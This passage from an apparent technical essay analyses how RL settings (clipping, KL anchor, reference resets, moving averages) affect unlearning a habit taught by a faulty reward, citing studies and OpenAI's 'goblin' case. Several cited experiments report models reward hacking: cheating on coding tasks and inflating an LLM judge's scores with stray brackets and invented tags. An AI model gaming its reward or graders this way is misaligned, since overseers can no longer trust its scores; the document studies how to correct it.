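No published study seems to have corrected a reward, then varied the limits and counted the updates until a habit disappears. Prasad varied the size of the reward distortion, and He and colleagues compared training methods. *Countdown-Code* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the starting model matters. Its Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model learned to cheat from supervised examples. When the researchers removed those examples and then ran the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero throughout. But removing the examples changed the starting policy, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the reference model.

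A better test would begin with a language model that has had no reinforcement learning. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) chose such models because earlier reinforcement learning could interact with the behaviour under study or mask it. The experimenters would reward needless re-runs until the habit reached 99%, save the policy, and then deduct 0.05 for each one. Every run would start from that same saved policy and make several passes over each batch, so that clipping can act. The runs would differ in three settings:

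- the clipping range ε, at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4;
- the anchor coefficient β, at 0, 0.001 or 0.04;
- the reference model, which is either the original model or a copy of the saved policy with the habit.

The reference makes no difference when β is 0, so this comes to 15 combinations. The experimenters would record how many updates each run takes to bring the habit below 50% and below 1%, and how well the policy does on ordinary tasks. A second set of runs could include at least one response without the habit in every group, to distinguish slow learning from a lack of such responses to learn from.

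Such runs could refute the formulas' predictions. If the upper clipping limit is what limits the speed of change, reaching even odds should take about 41, 22 and 12 updates at the three values of ε. If the anchor determines the end point and rewards keep their original scale, a habit present in the reference should stay at about 97% with β = 0.04 and almost vanish with β = 0.001, whatever the clipping range. If neither setting matters, sampling or the network is the more likely obstacle.

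Each combination would need several random seeds. *SimHack* (2026), which recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding tasks, found that when reward hacking starts depends on the training recipe, chance and the model's initial tendency to hack. Its simulator predicted the timing better than five real runs of the same recipe, so five seeds may be too few. Ten seeds would mean 150 runs, fewer than half as many as *SimHack* recorded. Runs in which the habit never falls below 50% should stay in the results, because leaving them out would make the policy seem to change faster under the tightest limits than it does.

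## Loosening the limits after a reward has been corrected

After correcting a reward, it makes sense to start with the changes that disturb the rest of training least. The first is to get the action it now favors into the samples, because the reward can't reinforce an action the policy never tries. The next options, in order, are to widen the upper clip, lower the KL coefficient β, replace the reference model, let the reference move with the policy, and train without a reference. Replacing the reference needs the most care, because a new reference copied from the policy at the wrong moment preserves the old habit.

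### Getting the alternative into the samples

*ExTra* (2026) proves that when all rewards in a GRPO group are equal, the group's reward gradient is zero whatever the clipping range. Loosening a step limit therefore does not help the policy learn from the rewards in such groups.

The easiest remedy is for the engineer to tell the coding agent, in some training prompts, to edit straight away if its test results are fresh. Suppose this raises the probability of an immediate edit from 0.0001 to 0.3. What the policy learns then depends on how the training code handles the instruction.

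- If the instruction stays in the prompt during the update, the agent learns to edit straight away when told to. That has to carry over to prompts without the instruction, which it may or may not do.
- If the code removes the instruction but keeps the true sampling probabilities, each edit gets a ratio of 0.0001/0.3, or about 0.0003. This small weight cancels the extra samples, so the expected push is as weak as before. It is much less noisy, though, and the upper clip doesn't apply until the probability reaches 0.36.
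- If the code also recomputes the old probabilities without the instruction, ratios start at 1 and the push from these edits is about 3,000 times stronger. The update is then biased towards the instructed behaviour, and the clip again allows a rise of only a fifth per batch.

Demonstrations have better evidence behind them. Brief supervised training rescued GRPO in both the forgetting and the cheating experiments. Afterwards, the engineer should replace the reference model with a copy of the newly trained policy. Suppose the old reference model re-runs its tests 99.99% of the time, demonstrations lower the policy's rate to 90%, β is 0.04 and each re-run lowers the reward by 0.05. The rate climbs back to 99.97% if the old reference stays in place, but settles at 72% if the new copy replaces it. The policy imitates everything in the demonstrations, however, including their mistakes.

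A higher sampling temperature makes all choices more random. *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's report on long training runs, found that a temperature of 0.6 made early training unstable, while 1.2 worked better both early and late. When one choice is nearly certain, a higher temperature adds little to the probability of an alternative, because it only divides the log-odds. Going from 1 to 1.2 raises an alternative's probability from 0.01% to about 0.05%. A temperature of 2 would raise it to 1%, but would also make the rest of the response incoherent.

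An entropy bonus pulls the policy toward even odds, much as the KL penalty pulls it toward the reference. With a bonus of size c, the log-odds settle at (Δ + β · z_ref)/(β + c). For a reference at z_ref = 6, β = 0.05 and a corrected gap of −0.2, a bonus of 0.01 lowers the habit's final rate from 88% to 84%, and no bonus, however large, lowers it below 50%. Once the policy favors the alternative, the bonus keeps the habit more frequent than it would otherwise be. The bonus is therefore more useful as a precaution, before a habit becomes certain. *Scaling Up RL* describes a fixed coefficient as brittle to tune. Its version switched the bonus on and off to hold entropy near a target, which slowed the loss of entropy, but the target was another sensitive setting.

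### Widening the upper clip

Raising the upper clip limit lets the policy move faster toward the same end point. With the limit at 1.4, as in *Scaling Up RL*, an alternative whose probability rises as fast as the clip allows goes from 0.01 to 0.5 in 12 batches instead of 22. Starting from 0.0001, it takes 26 batches instead of 47. NVIDIA's team got their best validation scores at 1.4 and saw less loss of entropy.

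In Zhang and colleagues' runs, by contrast, a wider clipping range substantially reduced entropy. But they loosened both limits at once, from 0.9 and 1.1 to 0.8 and 1.28, and the looser lower limit could account for the drop. In NVIDIA's tests, a tighter lower limit kept entropy higher, though it didn't improve learning. An engineer who wants more exploration should probably raise the upper limit and leave the lower one unchanged.

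The wider limit applies to every rare token with a positive advantage, including one whose advantage was positive by chance. It has no effect in a run that takes one gradient step per batch. Widening the limit also made no difference to the unlearnable mathematics problems or to PPO's collapse on Procgen, so it is worth trying only if the measurements show that clipping removes the alternative's gradient.

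### Lowering β

The other options all change the anchor. The table shows their effects on two versions of the coding agent, using the earlier recursion with λ = 0.95, β = 0.05 and a corrected gap of −0.2. The first version learned the habit in training, so the reference is at even odds and the policy is at z = 4. In the second, the reference already had the habit, with z_ref = 6 and the policy at z = 10. Each cell gives the round in which the habit reaches even odds, followed by its final rate.

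| Change to the anchor | Acquired habit | Habit in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14; 1.8% | never; 88% |
| β halved at the correction | 16; 0.03% | 69; 12% |
| Reference reset just before the correction | never; 50% | never; 99.8% |
| Reference reset at round 40 | 14; 0.09% | 68; 27% |
| Reference reset at round 100 | 14; 0.04% | 114; 12% |
| Moving-average reference from the correction on | 14; towards 0% | 117; towards 0% |
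| Anchor dropped at the correction | 19; towards 0% | 48; towards 0% |

Halving β doubles how far the corrected reward can move the policy from the reference. The acquired habit takes two more rounds to fade, because the pull towards the clean reference is weaker, but the end point is lower in both columns. Unlike a reset, halving β works whether it is done early or late, but it doesn't help if the correction removed a reward without adding a penalty. In that case, a lower β only slows the return to the reference.

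It makes sense to check whether β is already negligible before lowering it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a KL coefficient of 0.001 for one of its models. At that value, a deduction of 0.05 can move the log-odds by 50, enough to overturn any habit in these examples. GRPO's published penalty is a partial exception because it can preserve the last few per cent of a reference policy's habit even when β is that small.

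Lowering β also weakens the KL penalty on every other change in the policy's behavior. If the corrected reward has another flaw, the policy can move further from the reference policy to exploit it.

### Resetting the reference

A reset replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy, so the penalty starts again from zero. In the second column of the table, the habit levels off at z = 2, a rate of 88%. A reset at that point lowers the end point to z = −2 (12%), and another reset lowers it to z = −6 (0.25%).

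For the acquired habit, resetting the reference can do harm. If the engineer resets it just before the correction takes effect, the new reference contains the habit at z = 4, and the corrected reward can reduce the habit only to 50%. The habit would fall to about 2% if the engineer kept the old reference.

Resetting the reference to the current policy lowers the end point only if the policy shows the habit less often than the reference does. This becomes true in round 14 in both columns. Before then, the engineer should keep the existing reference or use another checkpoint. The formula doesn't require the new reference to be the current policy, so any saved model that does the task well and rarely shows the habit will work.

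Many training runs reset the reference policy on a schedule, whether or not the policy has learned a bad habit. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a 32-billion-parameter run that replaced the reference every 400 steps. Zhang and colleagues update theirs after a fixed number of steps or when the average KL passes a target, so that the first checkpoint doesn't constrain the policy too much. A growing habit also raises the KL, so the KL trigger could copy the habit into the reference while the faulty reward is still reinforcing it.

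Resetting the reference can also keep a policy from changing too fast. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward favours shorter reasoning, and a model that changes too fast learns to stop early and forgets how to reason. A penalty for moving away from a periodically updated reference lets the model change a lot in small stages.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that repeatedly resetting the reference has the same effect as lowering the penalty. If training converges in each of k stages, the final policy is the same as with the original reference and a penalty of β/k. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses the same scaling, with a nominal penalty of β₀/m in round m.

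This equivalence assumes that the reward is the same in every stage. If the reward changes, the earlier stages still affect the policy. With a gap of +0.2 and β = 0.05, each completed stage adds 4 to the habit's log-odds. After three such stages and a reset, the reference is at z = 12, and it takes three full stages under the corrected reward to get back to even odds. Frequent resets therefore make the policy slow to lose old habits, as it would be without an anchor.

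### What the experiments with resets found

*Scaling Up RL* introduced its resets because the KL term came to dominate the loss, which is surprising with a β of only 0.0001. One possible reason is that the KL estimate has no upper bound. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.99 and the policy gives it 0.0001, a single sample of that token adds a penalty of about 1 even after scaling by β, roughly the size of an ordinary advantage.

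Scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply when NVIDIA's team extended the first of its eight training runs, but validation scores kept improving when the team instead reset the reference policy and continued with the same settings. This is the cleanest comparison in the report, but the reset also cleared the optimiser's stored averages of past gradients. In Adam, the average of squared gradients takes about 700 steps to fade by half at the usual setting, so large gradients from before a correction can keep later steps small. Clearing these averages might therefore speed up a correction even if the reference policy stayed the same. Later runs also changed the data, the reward, the number of responses or the context length, so it is hard to isolate the effect of resets in them.

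Ackermann and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They used a learned reward model to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and a separate, stronger reward model to evaluate the summaries. The table gives the share of summaries that the stronger reward model rated above a reference summary.

| Model | Before RL | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
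| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The experiments used one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. The β values tried for the Pythia models ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 without resets and from 0.2 to 0.4 with them, so the KL penalty in each stage was much stronger than in the runs without resets.

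Lowering β did not work as well as resetting the reference, which suggests that resets do more than weaken the penalty. For the smaller Pythia model, no constant β matched the resets. Dividing β by the stage number while keeping the old reference beat a constant β but also fell short of the resets. A run with β = 0.06 and no resets had a similar training reward after 1,200 steps to a run with β = 0.3 and resets, as the formula predicts, but the stronger judge scored the run with resets much higher.

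Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the flatness of the solution. During a long stage the gradient shrinks, and the policy settles where small changes barely affect its reward. They argue that reward models are more accurate in such places. Their measurements support the link, since the reward model's error fell along with the gradient within each stage, but the proof assumes continuous actions, which language models don't have. For someone removing a habit, the result is encouraging about quality, but it doesn't show how quickly the habit would fade, because the reward never changed during training. The best results also came from stages of 200 steps or more, and an unwanted habit could remain in the reference throughout each stage.

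### A reference that moves with the policy

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, replace sudden resets by a moving average of the network's weights:

reference ← η · reference + (1 − η) · policy.

The reference then trails the policy, and an inherited habit no longer has a fixed end point. The table's example averages log-odds, with η = 0.99 in every round. After an initial drop, the habit's log-odds fall by about 0.033 per round for as long as the gap lasts. Zhang and Ba recommend η = 0.99 with an update every ten steps, which is close to 0.999 per step. At that rate the habit would take about 570 rounds to reach even odds.

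Using a moving average of the policy as the reference removes the need to choose when to reset the reference, but the average follows the policy into bad behavior as well as good. If averaging is already running during training on the faulty reward, the reference slowly acquires the habit that the reward taught and can no longer help the policy unlearn it. For such habits, it is therefore better to start averaging after the correction than before it.

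Zhang and Ba also derive that the scheme is stable only if the learning rate times β times the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix stays below 1 + η. When this product is above η, the gap between policy and reference oscillates. They assume that the gradient hardly changes from step to step, which is false at the moment the reward is corrected.

In their experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer questions with a search engine. Average accuracy on seven datasets was 31.2% with GRPO and a fixed reference, and 34.8% with the moving reference. Adding a better estimate of the KL divergence raised accuracy to 42.3%, a larger gain than from the moving reference. An older method that combines a moving reference with a penalty on whole responses reached only 10.6%, so the form of the penalty matters a lot.

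Zhang and Ba got the 42.3% by measuring KL from the reference to the policy. The usual direction, from the policy to the reference, gave 36.4% without an added term that encourages entropy. The higher-scoring direction is a risk when the aim is to remove an unwanted habit, because it penalises the policy for giving up anything the reference does often.

### Dropping the anchor

Without an anchor, an inherited habit can disappear completely. In the table, it reaches even odds after 48 rounds, sooner than with any other change. An acquired habit takes five rounds longer to reach even odds without the anchor than with it, as in the earlier comparison.

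Published training reports differ on whether to keep the anchor. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped it, while Kimi K2's kept it. *DeepSeek-R1* and *Scaling Up RL* kept small penalties and reset the reference. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a science and mathematics model, dropped the anchor because two models didn't fit in the memory of its two GPUs. This is a good reason to drop the anchor, but it doesn't show how the anchor affects behaviour.

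NVIDIA's team suggest that the disagreement is partly due to which model training starts from. They think the arguments for removing the penalty often apply to base models without fine-tuning, whereas they started from a model that already reasoned coherently and found a small penalty helpful. Zhang and Ba say they needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. The collapse in *Target Policy Optimization* concerned a step penalty, so it isn't further evidence for the anchor.

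*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that with β = 0, the objective contains no reference to the original model, so nothing in it discourages the policy from forgetting other abilities.

A second set of results from Ackermann and colleagues suggests that how much this matters depends on the reward. They compared four ways of training Qwen2.5 models. The figures for AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, are win rates under a learned reward. The figures for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are the share of correct answers, and the reward came from either an exact check or a small language model acting as judge.

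| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, exact check, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, exact check, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |
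| GSM8K, model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

Dropping the penalty did no harm when answers were checked exactly, and it helped the smaller model. But when a model judged the answers, training without a penalty took the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, and models learned to raise their scores with stray brackets and invented tags. An engineer who corrects a reward with a rule, such as a fixed deduction for each re-run, still risks this kind of exploitation if the rest of the reward comes from a model. The GSM8K runs used a β of 0.05 that wasn't tuned for the task, so a weaker penalty might have done better. Resets no longer had a clear advantage in these runs, and did worse than a plain penalty for the two larger models.

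Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation, which penalises the size of the gradient. It needs a second gradient computation on slightly shifted weights. It steers training towards flat solutions without tying the policy to a reference, which removes the fixed end point that keeps an inherited habit at 88%. However, they warn that the method may favour a solution that is flat but wrong. A near-certain habit is flat in this sense because its gradient almost vanishes, so the method needs testing on habits before anyone relies on it to remove one.

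### When the next model inherits the habit

Loosening the anchor in one run doesn't help if the habit gets into the next model through its training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions of the creatures rose further with GPT-5.4, mostly among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

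To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The diagnostic procedure includes the same comparison of rewards with and without a habit.

OpenAI applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as the words became more frequent under that prompt, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. A behaviour learned under one instruction can therefore carry over to prompts that lack the instruction. This gives some hope for using instructions to get an alternative into the samples, though it is a single case and the behaviour was a figure of speech.

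OpenAI also describes a loop in which the reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many of these words, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The fine-tuning data probably passed on the habit, but OpenAI published no comparison with and without the contaminated examples to confirm this. Its account also omits the KL settings, so we can't tell from it whether a KL penalty helped preserve the words.

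If a model learns a habit from its fine-tuning data and then becomes the reference for reinforcement learning, the new run starts in the table's right-hand column. Filtering the fine-tuning examples lowers z_ref before the run begins, which no reset can do. It was too late to filter them for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction does not change the model's weights, and OpenAI's post includes a command that starts Codex without it.
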